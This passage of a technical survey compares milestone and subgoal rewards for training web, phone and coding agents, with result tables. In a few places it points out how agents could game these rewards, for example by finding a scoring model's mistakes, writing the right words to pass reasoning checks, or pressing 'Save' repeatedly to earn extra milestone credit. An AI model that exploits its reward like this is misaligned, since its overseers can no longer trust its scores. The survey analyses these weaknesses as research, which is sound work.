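- The fourth subgoal is often the goal itself. Completing "open details for the invoice" is evidence of progress, but completing "identify grand total amount" is close to a second opinion on whether the task succeeded.
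- The attempts covered many tasks. Agents complete more subgoals on easy tasks and also succeed more often, so part of the agreement may reflect how hard each task was. Training needs to know which of two attempts at the same task got further.

The low recall also leaves part of the method unexplained. MiRA builds its progress labels from successful attempts, using a formula that assumes each one completed every subgoal. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they label a success that skipped one.

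### What the agent gained

The test was WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on websites modeled on real ones, including a shop, a forum, a map, and GitLab. The agent was Gemma 3, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google. It completed 6.4% of the tasks with no special training and 30.9% after *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate recorded solutions. Its success rate rose to about 35% with reinforcement learning but no progress critic, and to 43.0% with the full method.

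The progress critic therefore added about 8 points, or 13 tasks. Wang and colleagues averaged these comparisons over three runs, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the gain. The advantage remained when they gave each agent eight tries at a task.

The gains were uneven across sites. With MiRA, Gemma succeeded on 56.7% of GitLab tasks, compared with 43.3% with WebRL, a strong method without milestones. On the shop's administration pages, it succeeded on 54.3% of tasks with MiRA and 40.0% with WebRL. Both methods scored 30.8% on map tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that GitLab and administration tasks require steps in a set order, which should suit milestones. However, the site-level figures are based on few tasks. The GitLab gap, for example, is four tasks out of 30.

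The planner was worse at the tasks than the agent it helped to train. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 23.0% of them by itself, and 32.1% when it used the subgoals as a checklist and reviewed its progress before acting. A planner can evidently outline tasks that it often fails to carry out. It is easier, for example, to know that an invoice has a page than to find the right button on an unfamiliar page.

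The experiments don't show whether the planner's milestones are better than other possible ones, because Wang and colleagues didn't train an agent on subgoals written by people, or on random ones, as the BEACON experiments did. The 8 points measure the effect of the whole critic, including whatever a much smaller model learns about websites from Gemini's judgments of progress.

After imitation training, the agent got stuck midway in about 33% of attempts. WebRL reduced this to about 25% and MiRA to about 21%, so reinforcement learning without milestones would probably have produced most of the improvement. Wrong terminations, in which the agent stops and gives an incorrect answer, rose to about 31%.

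Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the rise. Training heavily rewards successful endings, so agents learn to stop even when they are unsure, which happened with every trained agent they examined. The model that judges success also tends to accept an attempt that ends on the right page without checking the details of the answer. Wang and colleagues consider the change an improvement because the agent now gets far enough to give a wrong answer. That is reasonable for research, but a user may prefer an agent that visibly gets stuck to one that confidently reports a wrong answer.

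The progress critic may have made this worse. It was trained only on successful attempts, in which the last steps always lead up to full progress, so its training data included no attempts that ended badly. It could easily predict high progress for any ending that looks plausible. Nobody has tested this, and the rise also occurs in agents trained without the critic, so the critic can't be the whole explanation.

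### Checklists that score each action

MiRA's planner receives the task and the starting page, while other planners receive more information. In *WEB-SHEPHERD*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write checklists and then score an agent's actions against them. They began with 851 tasks that people had designed and carried out on real websites. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a checklist for each task from the task and its recorded solution. It wrote further checklists from instructions alone, for a total of about 3,600. The trained model, Web-Shepherd, needs only an instruction and a web address to write a checklist for a new task.

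As the agent works, Web-Shepherd labels each checklist item "Yes", "In Progress", or "No". An item's score is the probability of "Yes" plus half the probability of "In Progress", and an action's score is the average over the items. For example, if one of four items is certainly "Yes", one is certainly "In Progress", and two are certainly "No", the action's score is 0.375.

To study how much checklist quality matters, Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate checklists from one to five against a reference list for the same task. GPT-4o's own lists received 4.16 and those of the larger Web-Shepherd model 3.91. An early version of their model, trained to produce checklists without first writing out an analysis of the task, received 2.97. Of the three detailed ratings, every model scored lowest on including all the key steps, so planners apparently leave steps out more often than they add wrong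 ones.

They then tested how well models score actions with different checklists. At each step, the model had to pick a person's recorded action out of five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. These are the percentages of correct picks:

| Tasks | GPT-4o, no checklist | GPT-4o, own checklist | GPT-4o, reference checklist | Web-Shepherd, own checklist | Web-Shepherd, reference checklist |
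|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, new tasks | 28.8 | 39.4 | 46.5 | 80.3 | 82.4 |
| Mind2Web, new websites | 26.4 | 32.4 | 52.0 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Mind2Web, new domains | 33.6 | 36.9 | 51.3 | 76.7 | 85.9 |
| WebArena | 37.7 | 34.8 | 53.6 | 94.2 | 95.7 |

Reference checklists helped GPT-4o a great deal. The checklists it wrote itself provided less than a quarter of that benefit in three of the four groups, and on WebArena they were slightly worse than having no checklist. GPT-4o had rated its own lists highly, so a high rating does not guarantee that a list will help in choosing the next action.

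Kim and colleagues conclude that better checklists make scores more reliable, up to a limit set by the scoring model's ability. The table supports this, but the test counts a person's recorded action as correct. If the reference checklists came from recorded solutions, as many of the training checklists did, they may help partly by hinting at the route that person took.

Web-Shepherd has worked well for choosing actions. An agent running on the small model GPT-4o-mini completed 23.6% of WebArena-Lite tasks alone, and 34.6% when it proposed five actions at each step and Web-Shepherd picked one. When GPT-4o-mini picked the action instead, using a checklist, the agent completed 24.2%. Kim and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later work because of its cost. Training would be a harder test, since an agent that makes thousands of attempts against a scoring model has far more opportunity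 to find the model's mistakes than one that only proposes five actions at each step.

### Yes/no items written from a finished conversation

*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the planner a complete solution to read. Its agents talk with a user and call tools such as search engines or databases. GPT-5 reads a finished conversation and writes a checklist for each *turn*, which runs from a user's message to the agent's reply. A language model also wrote the conversations, so the method falls between planning and learning from demonstrations. It costs about ten cents per conversation.

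Each item is a yes/no question with a stated condition for passing, examples of failure, and a pointer to the evidence in the original conversation. In one example, the payment on a van exceeds the user's $500 target. The question is whether the agent suggests cheaper options instead of writing a caption. The agent passes if its reply offers at least one way to cut the cost and contains no caption. The item is worth 0.2 of that turn's reward and depends on an earlier item.

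Some items are compulsory, and the attempt ends when one fails, because the user's later messages are fixed in advance and may stop making sense if the agent goes wrong. If no compulsory item fails, the reward for an attempt is the total weight of the items passed, averaged over turns.

Zhang and colleagues prefer yes/no items because a judge model's scores on a scale tend to vary between readings. Under GRPO, even a small random difference in scores can determine which attempt training reinforces. When they rewarded individual steps, the agent improved quickly and then collapsed, whereas with one total reward for the whole conversation it learned more slowly but kept improving. They attribute the collapse to noise in the judgments and the simulated tools. On this evidence, a detailed checklist can be useful even if the agent receives only the final sum.

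After this training, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 26.8% on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, compared with 18.4% from imitating the same conversations. On ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, the scores were 68.2 and 55.3. Practice with this reward therefore beat imitation on both benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the checklist with a single judgment of whether the conversation went well, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from dividing the task into items.

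### How planners go wrong, and what helps

Planners write milestones for pages, buttons and other features that a website doesn't have. Kim and colleagues list this among the three most common errors in their system. In one case, the checklist required a visit to a customer reviews section that didn't exist.

An invented milestone, like a checkpoint for a page that no longer exists, does little harm if the checker always returns "No". A checker that gives partial credit for looking does more harm, because it rewards the agent for searching for something that isn't there.

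The obvious safeguard against invented milestones is to show the planner the site. MiRA supplies a screenshot of the first page, Web-Shepherd learned partly from recorded solutions, and the CM2 planner reads a complete one. None of the three papers measures how many invented milestones this prevents. A screenshot also shows little of the pages further in. For a question about recent Xbox controllers, which Wang and colleagues list among their shopping tasks, the planner's first subgoal was to search Wikipedia. If the answer was also available in the shop, an agent that looked there would have missed every subgoal except perhaps the last.

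Showing a planner one solution gives it more information, but the planner may then write milestones that require that solution. Zhang and colleagues instruct GPT-5 to accept different operations that produce the same result, but their template includes an item that checks whether the agent called a particular tool with particular settings.

MiRA's planner has to write four subgoals for every task, so a subgoal can cover too much or too little work. For a request to like every post by a certain user on a forum, the third subgoal is to like the first post and the fourth is to like all the others. An agent that likes nine posts out of ten has therefore completed no more subgoals than one that likes a single post. The interpolated labels give progress values between subgoals, but they assume that progress is even over time. For future work, Wang and colleagues suggest planners that adjust the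 number of subgoals, and progress estimates that account for difficulty.

The other two systems differ in how much each item covers. Kim and colleagues combine related actions, so that applying two filters becomes one item called "filtering", because the order of the filters shouldn't matter. Zhang and colleagues split items until each tests one thing, so that a judge can answer yes or no. Finer items are easier to judge but allow fewer routes through the task. Nobody has trained the same agent on both kinds. Some planners avoid part of this trade-off by producing a graph of which subgoals depend on which, instead of a list in a fixed order.

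MiRA's sample subgoals include identifying the most recent order and finding the fastest route by car. Neither changes anything on the website that a checker could use to confirm it was done, and the same is true of reviewing the GitLab to-do list.

CM2 has the most thorough safeguards here, with its pass conditions and pointers to evidence. They are less strict than they look, because GPT-5 may write items about the agent's private reasoning as well as its actions, and an agent can satisfy an item about its reasoning just by writing the right words. The early collapse under step-by-step rewards also suggests that even carefully specified items leave a lot of noise.

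When the same model plans and judges, it can make the same mistake in both roles. Suppose a user asks when their latest order will arrive, but the order has been cancelled. For a similar request, MiRA's planner, which is given only the starting page, made "extract status and estimated arrival date" the last subgoal. A checker that also expects an arrival date might accept an invented one and mark down an agent that correctly reported the cancellation.

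The systems differ in how far they separate writing milestones from judging them. Web-Shepherd both writes the checklist and scores actions against it. In CM2, GPT-5 writes the items and a much smaller model judges them. But the judge also produces the tools' simulated replies, so it may accept facts that it made up. The ratings of checklist quality aren't fully independent either. GPT-4o gave its highest rating, 4.21, to a model that Kim and colleagues had trained on checklists written by GPT-4o.

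In MiRA, Gemini both proposes the milestones and judges whether they have been completed, but the WebRL judge gives the final verdict during training. A milestone that Gemini wrongly marks as complete can affect the progress labels only if the WebRL judge accepts the attempt. This limits the effect of Gemini's errors, but the WebRL judge is also a language model, and Wang and colleagues attribute some of the wrong terminations to the judging of final answers. They regard using one model for planning, judging, and choosing new tasks as a step towards agents that improve themselves. They did not measure how often Gemini's plans and judgments contained the same error, which would require a person to read a sample of the attempts.

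## Key states extracted from expert demonstrations

A planner can invent a page that the website doesn't have. Demonstrations avoid this problem because an expert, either a person or a stronger model, has reached every state in the recording. But a recording of someone opening a GitLab to-do item includes every page they loaded on the way, even those they didn't need. The recording alone doesn't show which states are *key states*, the ones that mark real progress.

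### What two demonstrations give

Developers can turn demonstrations into milestones in three main ways. They can sample states at regular intervals, keep only the states that are common to successful attempts and absent from failed ones, or treat every step the expert took as a target.

Suppose two experts record themselves doing the GitLab task. One signs in, arrives at the front page, clicks the To-Do icon, and opens the top item in the list. The other signs in, arrives at the front page, opens a recent notification, and follows its link to the same item. The developer also has some failed attempts, in which an agent signed in and never left the front page. These are the targets that each approach would produce:

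| Approach | List recording only | Notification recording only | Both recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample every page | Front page, to-do list, item | Front page, notification, item | Two different sequences |
| Keep what successes share and failures lack | To-do list, item | Notification, item | Item |
| Treat every step as a target | Sign in, click the icon, click the top item | Sign in, open the notification, click the link | Two conflicting targets on the front page |

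Under any of these approaches, a developer who has only the list recording would reward agents for seeing the to-do list. If the developer has both recordings, the filter in the middle row correctly drops the list as optional, leaving only the open item, which the outcome reward already covers.

### States that successful attempts share

*Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density* (McGovern and Barto, 2001) describes an early version of the filter. The method looks for *bottlenecks*, which are states that an agent has to pass through to get from one part of its environment to another. The usual example is a doorway between two rooms on a grid. An agent can cross either room in many ways, but every path between the rooms goes through the doorway. McGovern and Barto applied the method to the agent's own attempts, but the same calculation works on demonstrations.

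The calculation gives each candidate state $c$ a score called its *diverse density*:

$$DD(c) = \prod_{i \,\in\, \text{successes}} p_i(c) \;\times \prod_{j \,\in\, \text{failures}} \bigl(1 - p_j(c)\bigr)$$

Here $p_i(c)$ is the probability that attempt $i$ contains the state. It can lie between 0 and 1 because a nearby state counts as a partial match. Suppose there are five successful attempts and no failures. The doorway is in all five, so it scores 1. A square in the middle of a room is in three of them and a weak match, say 0.1, in the other two, so it scores 0.01. Every successful attempt also contains the start and the goal, so these score highly too, and someone has to exclude the areas around them by hand.

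A single failed attempt can rule out a state. If the attempt definitely contains the state, one factor in this score is zero, so the whole product is zero. This happens to the doorway if an agent gets through it and then runs out of time. Early experiments with the method left out failed attempts.

Keeping only states that no failed attempt reached is also a poor fit for milestone rewards, because those states can't be used to tell failures apart. For training, keeping states that are more common in successes than in failures probably makes more sense.

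### How many demonstrations it takes

A single demonstration can't show which of its states were necessary, because there is no other success to compare it with. A second successful demonstration that skips the to-do list would show that the list is optional, but one that also uses the list would leave the question open.

The number of demonstrations needed depends on how varied the experts are. If a share $q$ of experts pass through an optional state, the chance that $n$ independent demonstrations all contain it is $q^n$. If half of experts pass through it, five demonstrations would all contain it about 3% of the time. If nine in ten do, a developer needs 29 demonstrations to bring that chance below 5%. Experts who learned from the same colleague, or who are copies of the same model, will share habits, so the true number may be much higher. More demonstrations also won't reveal a route that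 no expert takes.

For each optional state, the filter needs only one demonstration that avoids it, not a demonstration of every route. One GitLab recording avoids the list and one avoids the notification, but both pass through the front page, which an agent could skip by typing the list's address. In the example, the front page drops out only because failed attempts also reached it.

A developer can instead keep a separate set of milestones for each route and score every attempt against the set it fits best. An agent that got stuck after opening the notification would then earn partial credit, and so would one that got stuck on the list. However, every route needs its own demonstration, and attempts on a route without one get little or no credit.

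This also depends on what counts as the same state. The recordings share no states if a different timestamp is enough to make two screens different, and they share all of them if every GitLab page counts as the same state.

### Checkpoints from YouTube videos

Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) used the simplest approach in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, sampling states from the videos at intervals. They trained agents on three Atari games in which points are very rare. In the best known, Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of traps and needs about 100 steps to earn the first points. The videos don't record which buttons the player pressed. They also differ from the agent's game in colour and size, and sometimes have added text.

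To match the agent's screen with a video, Aytar and colleagues trained a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The network learned to predict the time between two video frames and the time between a frame and a snippet of sound. Sounds tend to accompany events such as jumping or picking something up, so the second task helps the network represent those events.

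They then placed a checkpoint every 16 frames along one video. At the frame rate they give, that is roughly one per second, or about 560 for a ten-minute video. The agent earned a reward of 0.5 whenever

$$e_a \cdot e_c > 0.5$$

and nothing the rest of the time. Here $e_a$ is the embedding of the agent's screen and $e_c$ is the embedding of the checkpoint, both centred and scaled to length 1. The product is 1 for identical embeddings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Order mattered too. After collecting checkpoint $n$, the agent could collect only $n+1$ or $n+2$, so it could skip one checkpoint but not two in a row.

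These are the scores of the best agents:

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human player | 4,743 | 6,464 | 69,571 |
| DQfD, an earlier method using demonstrations | 4,660 | 57 | 42,457 |
| Checkpoint reward only | 37,233 | 54,912 | 98,213 |
| Checkpoint reward and game score | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |

Without checkpoints, the same learning algorithm scored nothing in the first two games. Nobody had chosen the checkpoints for their importance, so milestones apparently don't have to be well chosen if there are enough of them and the agent can follow the whole route. Adding the game score to the reward raised the agent's score in Montezuma's Revenge by more than half, which suggests that the agent missed many points when it only followed the video.

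The result depended heavily on the checker. When Aytar and colleagues had it compare raw pixels instead of learned embeddings, the agent scored about 17,000 in Private Eye and made no progress in the other two games. The choice of video mattered less. Agents trained on three different players' videos of Montezuma's Revenge all cleared the first level, although one scored higher than the others.

Atari games suit this method because the rooms are in the same place every time. A GitLab account changes from day to day, so a checkpoint sampled from last month's recording may show a to-do item that no longer exists.

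### Demonstrated states as starting points

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) started each of the agent's games from a state saved in a recorded demonstration. The agent earned only the game's own points, with no reward for resembling the recording. It first started near the end of the demonstration, where little remained to be done. Once at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstrator's score from that point on, the starting point moved a little earlier, and this repeated until the agent was playing from the beginning.

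Their explanation uses a cliff walk with two choices at each of $N$ steps, one of which is fatal. An agent that starts at the beginning and acts randomly needs on the order of $2^N$ steps to first reach the reward. If it instead starts one step from the end, it needs only one correct choice, and once it has learned that choice, it can start two steps from the end. The total number of steps then grows roughly with $N^2$. For $N = 20$, that is a few hundred steps instead of about a million.

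The trained agent scored 74,500 points in about 12 minutes, compared with 71,500 in about 15 minutes for the demonstration. Much of its play mirrored the recording, but it picked up more diamonds. It also discovered that a key reappears after enough time, which Salimans and Chen hadn't known, and used this to take a different path. The agent lost nothing by leaving the demonstrated route, but under the checkpoint rule for the YouTube videos, the same detour would have earned no checkpoint reward until the agent returned to one of the next two checkpoints.

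But the agent didn't learn to play well in general. When the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the agent's average score fell to 10,000. The method worked much less well on Gravitar and Pitfall!. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so Salimans and Chen couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) later removed the need for a human player. Its program saved promising states, returned to them to explore further, and produced its own demonstrations for an agent to imitate.

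Starting from saved states requires an environment that a developer can restore, such as a desktop computer running in a virtual machine. A developer can't rewind a live website in the same way. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that splits a long task into milestones, such as updating a record, preparing a report, and exporting it as a searchable PDF. Whenever an attempt passes a milestone's check, the system saves the workspace and the agent's notes, and later attempts continue from there. If the final result passes the original test, the joined segments become a demonstration for training. A planner writes the milestones, so the demonstration comes from the milestones instead of the other way round.

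### Rewards for matching each step

Other researchers reward language-model agents for choosing the same action as the expert. In *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*, from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cook in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen. The model sees a state from an expert's trajectory and chooses one action $a$. Its reward is

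$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a \text{ is the expert's action in state } s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This counts for 0.9 of the total, and correct formatting counts for the other 0.1. The agent never has to complete a whole task during training, so a long task becomes many short exercises, each with immediate feedback.

The expert was Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues collected about 100 of its successful attempts per recipe, favouring the shortest. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate these attempts, then used GRPO with the matching reward. These are the success rates in ten kitchens that the model had not seen:

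| | Burger | Cheeseburger | Double cheeseburger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, the expert | 53% | 73% | 20% |
| Small model after imitation | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Small model after imitation and matching rewards | 73% | 70% | 30% |

Each figure covers only about 30 attempts, so the small model's lead over its teacher on two recipes may be luck. The lead could also be real, because the training data left out the teacher's failures. The gain over imitation on burgers, from about 9 successes to 22, is less likely to be chance. Hu and colleagues didn't train an agent on the outcome alone, so the experiment can't show that matching the expert works better than rewarding success.

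The method assumes that each task has exactly one shortest solution. The GitLab task violates this assumption because the list and notification routes both take three actions. If the expert used the list, an agent that opens the notification gets no credit for an equally good choice.

Hu and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how often the trained agent finishes in the minimum number of steps. The proof counts finishing after a detour as a failure. The limit is the untrained model's success rate minus $4\delta$ for every remaining step, where $\delta$ bounds how much a model's behaviour can differ between a state it meets and a similar one from training. With $\delta = 0.01$ and ten steps left, the theorem allows the trained agent's success rate to be 40 percentage points lower than the untrained model's, so the evidence that the method helps comes from the experiments.

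The agent tolerated some poor demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced the expert's action with a worse one in half of the states, while ensuring the demonstrations still succeeded, the agent's success rate on burgers fell from 73% to 50%. That was still above the 30% from imitating clean demonstrations.

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Google Cloud AI Research, give partial credit for a near match. They split an expert's solution into steps, show the model everything up to a certain step, and ask for the next one. The model can reason however it likes first, because only the action affects the reward:

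$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

$T$ is the combined length of the two actions, and $M$ is the length of the stretches they share. A badly formatted response gets −1.

This measures similarity in wording, not effect. Suppose the expert reads a file with "cat a.py". In a character-by-character comparison, an agent that reads the wrong file with "cat b.py" scores 0.88, while an agent that reads the right file with "nl a.py", which prints it with line numbers, scores 0.67.

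Even so, the reward worked in practice. Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 difficult maths problems with solutions by DeepSeek R1, a stronger model. Before training, the model averaged 24.6% on four maths tests. Training it to imitate R1's full reasoning lowered its average to 16.6%, while rewarding only correct answers left it at 24.5%. The matching reward raised it to 27.6%, and training with the matching reward first and then a reward for correct answers raised it to 28.3%. The matching reward alone achieved only 24.7% without a filter that discarded exercises where all attempts earned nearly the same reward.

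One comparison was R³, which applies Salimans and Chen's approach to reasoning. It starts the model near the end of a solution, rewards only the final answer, and gradually moves the starting point earlier. R³ averaged 26.6%, so most of the gain did not require rewarding similarity to the expert's steps.

For coding, Deng and colleagues turned 5,000 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 single-step exercises. Training raised the share of bugs their model fixed in SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test built from real software projects, from 3.2% to 8.6%. SWE-Gym-7B, which was trained by imitation, fixed 4.2%. The reward may not account for the whole gap between the two trained models, because they learned from different sets of demonstrations. Deng and colleagues nevertheless call the comparison fair because both models started from the same base.

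### Sparse key states for today's agents

A developer can also ask a language model to pick a few important states from a recording. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the labelling model to choose steps that show "meaningful, verifiable progress" and explain each choice. Milestones must be at least three steps apart, and the model has to ignore stretches where the agent was stuck. In a recording of five or six steps, it may mark only the last one. These rules remove obvious clutter, but a single recording still doesn't show whether another route would have skipped a milestone. The CM2 checklists, which Zhang and colleagues derive from a single conversation, have the same limitation.

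In *ExpRL* (2026), a judge model extracts two to six checkpoints from a reference solution to a reasoning problem, then rates each step of the agent's reasoning from 1 to 5. A step gets a 5 if it directly advances the reference path, so a valid but different approach could get a low mark.

In coding, the accepted change that fixed a bug, called the *gold patch*, can be used instead of a recorded demonstration. It needs less filtering because it leaves out its author's detours. *SWE-MILE* (2026) derives two measures of progress from records of fixed bugs. The first is the share of relevant files that the agent has found and read, where the relevant files can be those the patch changed. Failed attempts to open a file don't count. The second is the number of tests that give the desired result after each change to the code. An agent might fix the bug in a different file from the patch, which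 the file measure would not reward, but the test measure counts any fix that produces the desired results.

For phone apps, *GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the last screen of a successful attempt. A model marks the parts of that screen that matter for the task, and a judge uses the marked screen as a reference to decide whether a new attempt succeeded. This makes the outcome reward more reliable and leaves the agent free to choose its route, but a failed attempt gets no credit for partial progress.

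Few published systems seem to reward web or desktop agents for reaching intermediate states taken from human recordings. Several recent systems use recordings as instructions instead. In *UI-Mate* (2026), the agent sees the relevant part of a demonstration and moves on to the next part when the screen meets a stated condition, but its reward depends only on the final state of the computer. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) describes a system that finds suitable video tutorials and shows the agent relevant parts while it works. An agent can ignore bad instructions without losing reward, but a bad milestone affects what it learns.

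### When the agent leaves the demonstrated states

Key-state rewards leave the agent free to choose its actions between milestones, whereas step-by-step imitation trains it to copy everything the expert did, including mistakes and unnecessary steps. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) therefore argues that builders of imitation data for coding agents must check whether the process is worth copying, as well as whether the final patch is correct.

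The matching rewards of Hu, Deng and their colleagues are closer to imitation in this respect. They also share its best-known weakness: the agent practises only on states the expert reached. If a trained agent opens the wrong project in GitLab, an expert who never did that can't have shown it how to get back, and its next choice may take it further from anything in its training. The theorem by Hu and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that every state the agent meets resembles a training state with the same correct action.

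Agents trained on key states do practise recovering, because they carry out whole attempts and have to continue after their own mistakes. An agent that opens the wrong project earns nothing until it gets back, and then it can earn reward again. Milestone rewards become a problem when an agent leaves the demonstrated states for a good reason. If eight attempts at the GitLab task all succeed, four through the list and four through the notification, and the list carries a milestone reward of 0.1, the list attempts score 1.1 and the others 1.0. The average is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so GRPO gives the list attempts an advantage of +1 and the notification attempts −1. A milestone reward of 0.01 would give almost exactly the same advantages.

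## Milestones drawn from the agent's own successful attempts

When an agent completes a task, such as opening a GitLab to-do item, the record of that attempt shows a route that works. A developer can extract milestones from the record much as they would from an expert's demonstration, but without needing an expert, and the agent has already reached every state in it. However, this method provides no milestones for tasks the agent has never completed, where telling failures apart would be most useful.

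An agent's successes also tend to be messier than an expert's. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one in which an agent took 28 actions to buy a shirt in WebShop, a simulated shop. Only six of them changed anything: searching, opening the product page, choosing the colour, size and fit, and buying. The rest were clicks on options the agent had already chosen, or on phrases such as "classic fit" that weren't buttons. A developer needs some way to separate the useful actions from the rest. ADMIRE, a training method for phone agents, uses a language model to do this. The method in *MileGPO* instead counts how often each state appears in successes and failures.

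### How ADMIRE writes and checks milestones

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes ADMIRE, which trains agents to operate an Android phone from screenshots. In each round of training, the agent makes eight attempts at each of four tasks. When an attempt succeeds, GPT-4o receives the screenshots from that attempt and a description of each action, with a prompt to list only the essential steps. GPT-4o replaces names, dates, and similar details with placeholders, so the list still works when the task comes up again with different details.

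After a later success, GPT-4o compares the new attempt with the existing list. It is instructed to keep the list unless the new attempt clearly shows a shorter, more precise, or more effective way to do the task. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that used to scroll through a page and then learns to use the search bar, so the milestones change to match.

Like a single demonstration, a single success can't show which steps were essential. Later successes correct the milestone list only if they look better than the first. If an agent first completes the GitLab task through the to-do list and later completes it through a notification in the same number of steps, GPT-4o keeps the existing milestones by default, so the notification route still earns less reward.

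Zheng and colleagues describe their milestones as "key state transitions", but in practice the milestones are actions. The prompt for revising them asks for executable steps that begin with a verb, and the checker compares each milestone with the agent's description of what it is doing. Sentence-BERT, a small language model, converts both sentences into embeddings, and the checker measures how similar these are:

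$$r_t = \begin{cases} s(a_t, m_p) & \text{if } s(a_t, m_p) > 0.75\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $a_t$ is the description of the action at step $t$, $m_p$ is the next milestone the agent has not yet reached, and $s$ is the similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings. The agent has to reach the milestones in order and can't skip any. Zheng and colleagues preferred embedding similarity to a language-model judge because it is far faster and almost as accurate.

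The checker compares sentences and doesn't use screenshots. To compare ADMIRE with another kind of reward, Zheng and colleagues wrote a prompt for a judge that does use them. The prompt includes an example in which the agent describes tapping "Add" but taps "Delete". The judge should reject that step, but the checker would accept it. The placeholders can also cause false matches, because a milestone about entering a name can't specify which name is correct. These errors matter little in a successful attempt, but in a failed one the milestones are the only source of credit, so a false match can reward the mistake that caused the failure.

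### Separate rules for successes and failures

ADMIRE calculates the milestone reward at each step differently depending on how the attempt ended:

$$R_{\text{mil}}(t) = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if the attempt succeeded}\\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{K} + 0.5\,r_t & \text{if the attempt failed}\end{cases}$$

$K$ is the number of milestones and $k$ is the number the agent has reached so far. In a success, only the steps that match a milestone earn anything extra, which is meant to stop training from reinforcing useless clicks. In a failure, every step after the first milestone earns something. The total reward for a step is

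$$R(t) = R_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.3 \cdot 0.99^{E}\, R_{\text{mil}}(t)$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, $R_{\text{format}}$ is −1 for a badly formatted action and 0 otherwise, and $E$ counts the training epochs. The weight on milestones therefore shrinks from 0.3 to about 0.11 after 100 epochs. Unlike ordinary GRPO, ADMIRE gives each step its own advantage, by comparing its reward with those of all the steps in the group's eight attempts.

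Suppose a task has four milestones. An agent reaches the first at step 3 and the second at step 6, each with a similarity of 0.8, then wanders around until it hits the limit of 20 steps. These are its rewards early in training:

| Steps | What happens | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Heads for milestone 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Reaches milestone 1 | 0.195 |
| 4–5 | Heads for milestone 2 | 0.075 |
| 6 | Reaches milestone 2 | 0.27 |
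| 7–20 | Wanders | 0.15 |

Each wandering step gets twice as much credit as each of the two useful actions before the second milestone. BEACON gives credit to the actions that lead up to a milestone, but this rule gives it mostly to the actions that follow one. If the other seven attempts made less progress, training would reinforce the wandering.

Even so, the $k/K$ term seems to help. Removing it from failed attempts hurt performance more than any other change Zheng and colleagues tried. Adding it to successful attempts also hurt performance. For ADMIRE, ranking failed attempts by how far they got may matter more than crediting exactly the right steps.

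If each milestone counts only once, a step in a failed attempt can earn at most 0.45, well below the 1 that every correctly formatted step earns in a successful one. The published algorithm doesn't guarantee this limit, because it keeps checking for the last milestone after the agent reaches it and counts every further match. If the code does the same, an agent whose last milestone is pressing "Save" could increase its reward in a failed attempt by pressing "Save" again.

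### Waiting for the first success

ADMIRE writes milestones before it scores the attempts. When one attempt in eight succeeds at a new task, the list drawn from it helps rank the other seven. The list stays in memory, so if all eight attempts fail the next time the task comes up, they can still receive different scores.

Zheng and colleagues tracked the share of tasks that had milestones because the agent had solved them at least once. It rose from 83.8% after 100 epochs to 89.7% after 200 and 92.7% at the end of training. The remaining 7.3%, presumably the hardest tasks, never had any milestones.

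Coverage this high depends on an agent that already succeeds fairly often. The larger of the two models in these experiments completed about a third of the test tasks before reinforcement learning. If an agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a developer would need about 125 groups of eight attempts, on average, to see one success.

After training, human experts rated the milestones on a five-point scale, based on whether the buttons and pages exist, whether the order is workable, and whether the level of detail is right. The average was 4.42, and 87.7% of the milestones received a 4 or 5. Fewer than 5% received the lowest rating, which covers invented screen elements and nonsensical orders. GPT-4o seems to invent things only rarely when it starts from a real success. The ratings are little evidence of whether the milestones are too narrow, because a list that describes one good route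 perfectly would score 5 even if another route skipped half of it.

### The same training with different sources

Zheng and colleagues also trained agents on milestones that people had written, which makes this one of the few experiments to vary the source of milestones within a single training method. They used two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that reads images, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The agents trained on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in 20 phone apps. The second test, MobileMiniWob++, has 92 shorter tasks in a single app and shows whether the training carries over to unfamiliar work. These are the success rates, in percent:

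| Model and reward | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWob++ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3B**, no reinforcement learning | 18.1 | 52.1 | 35.1 |
| Outcome reward | 26.7 | 55.6 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o judges each step | 27.5 | 54.3 | 40.9 |
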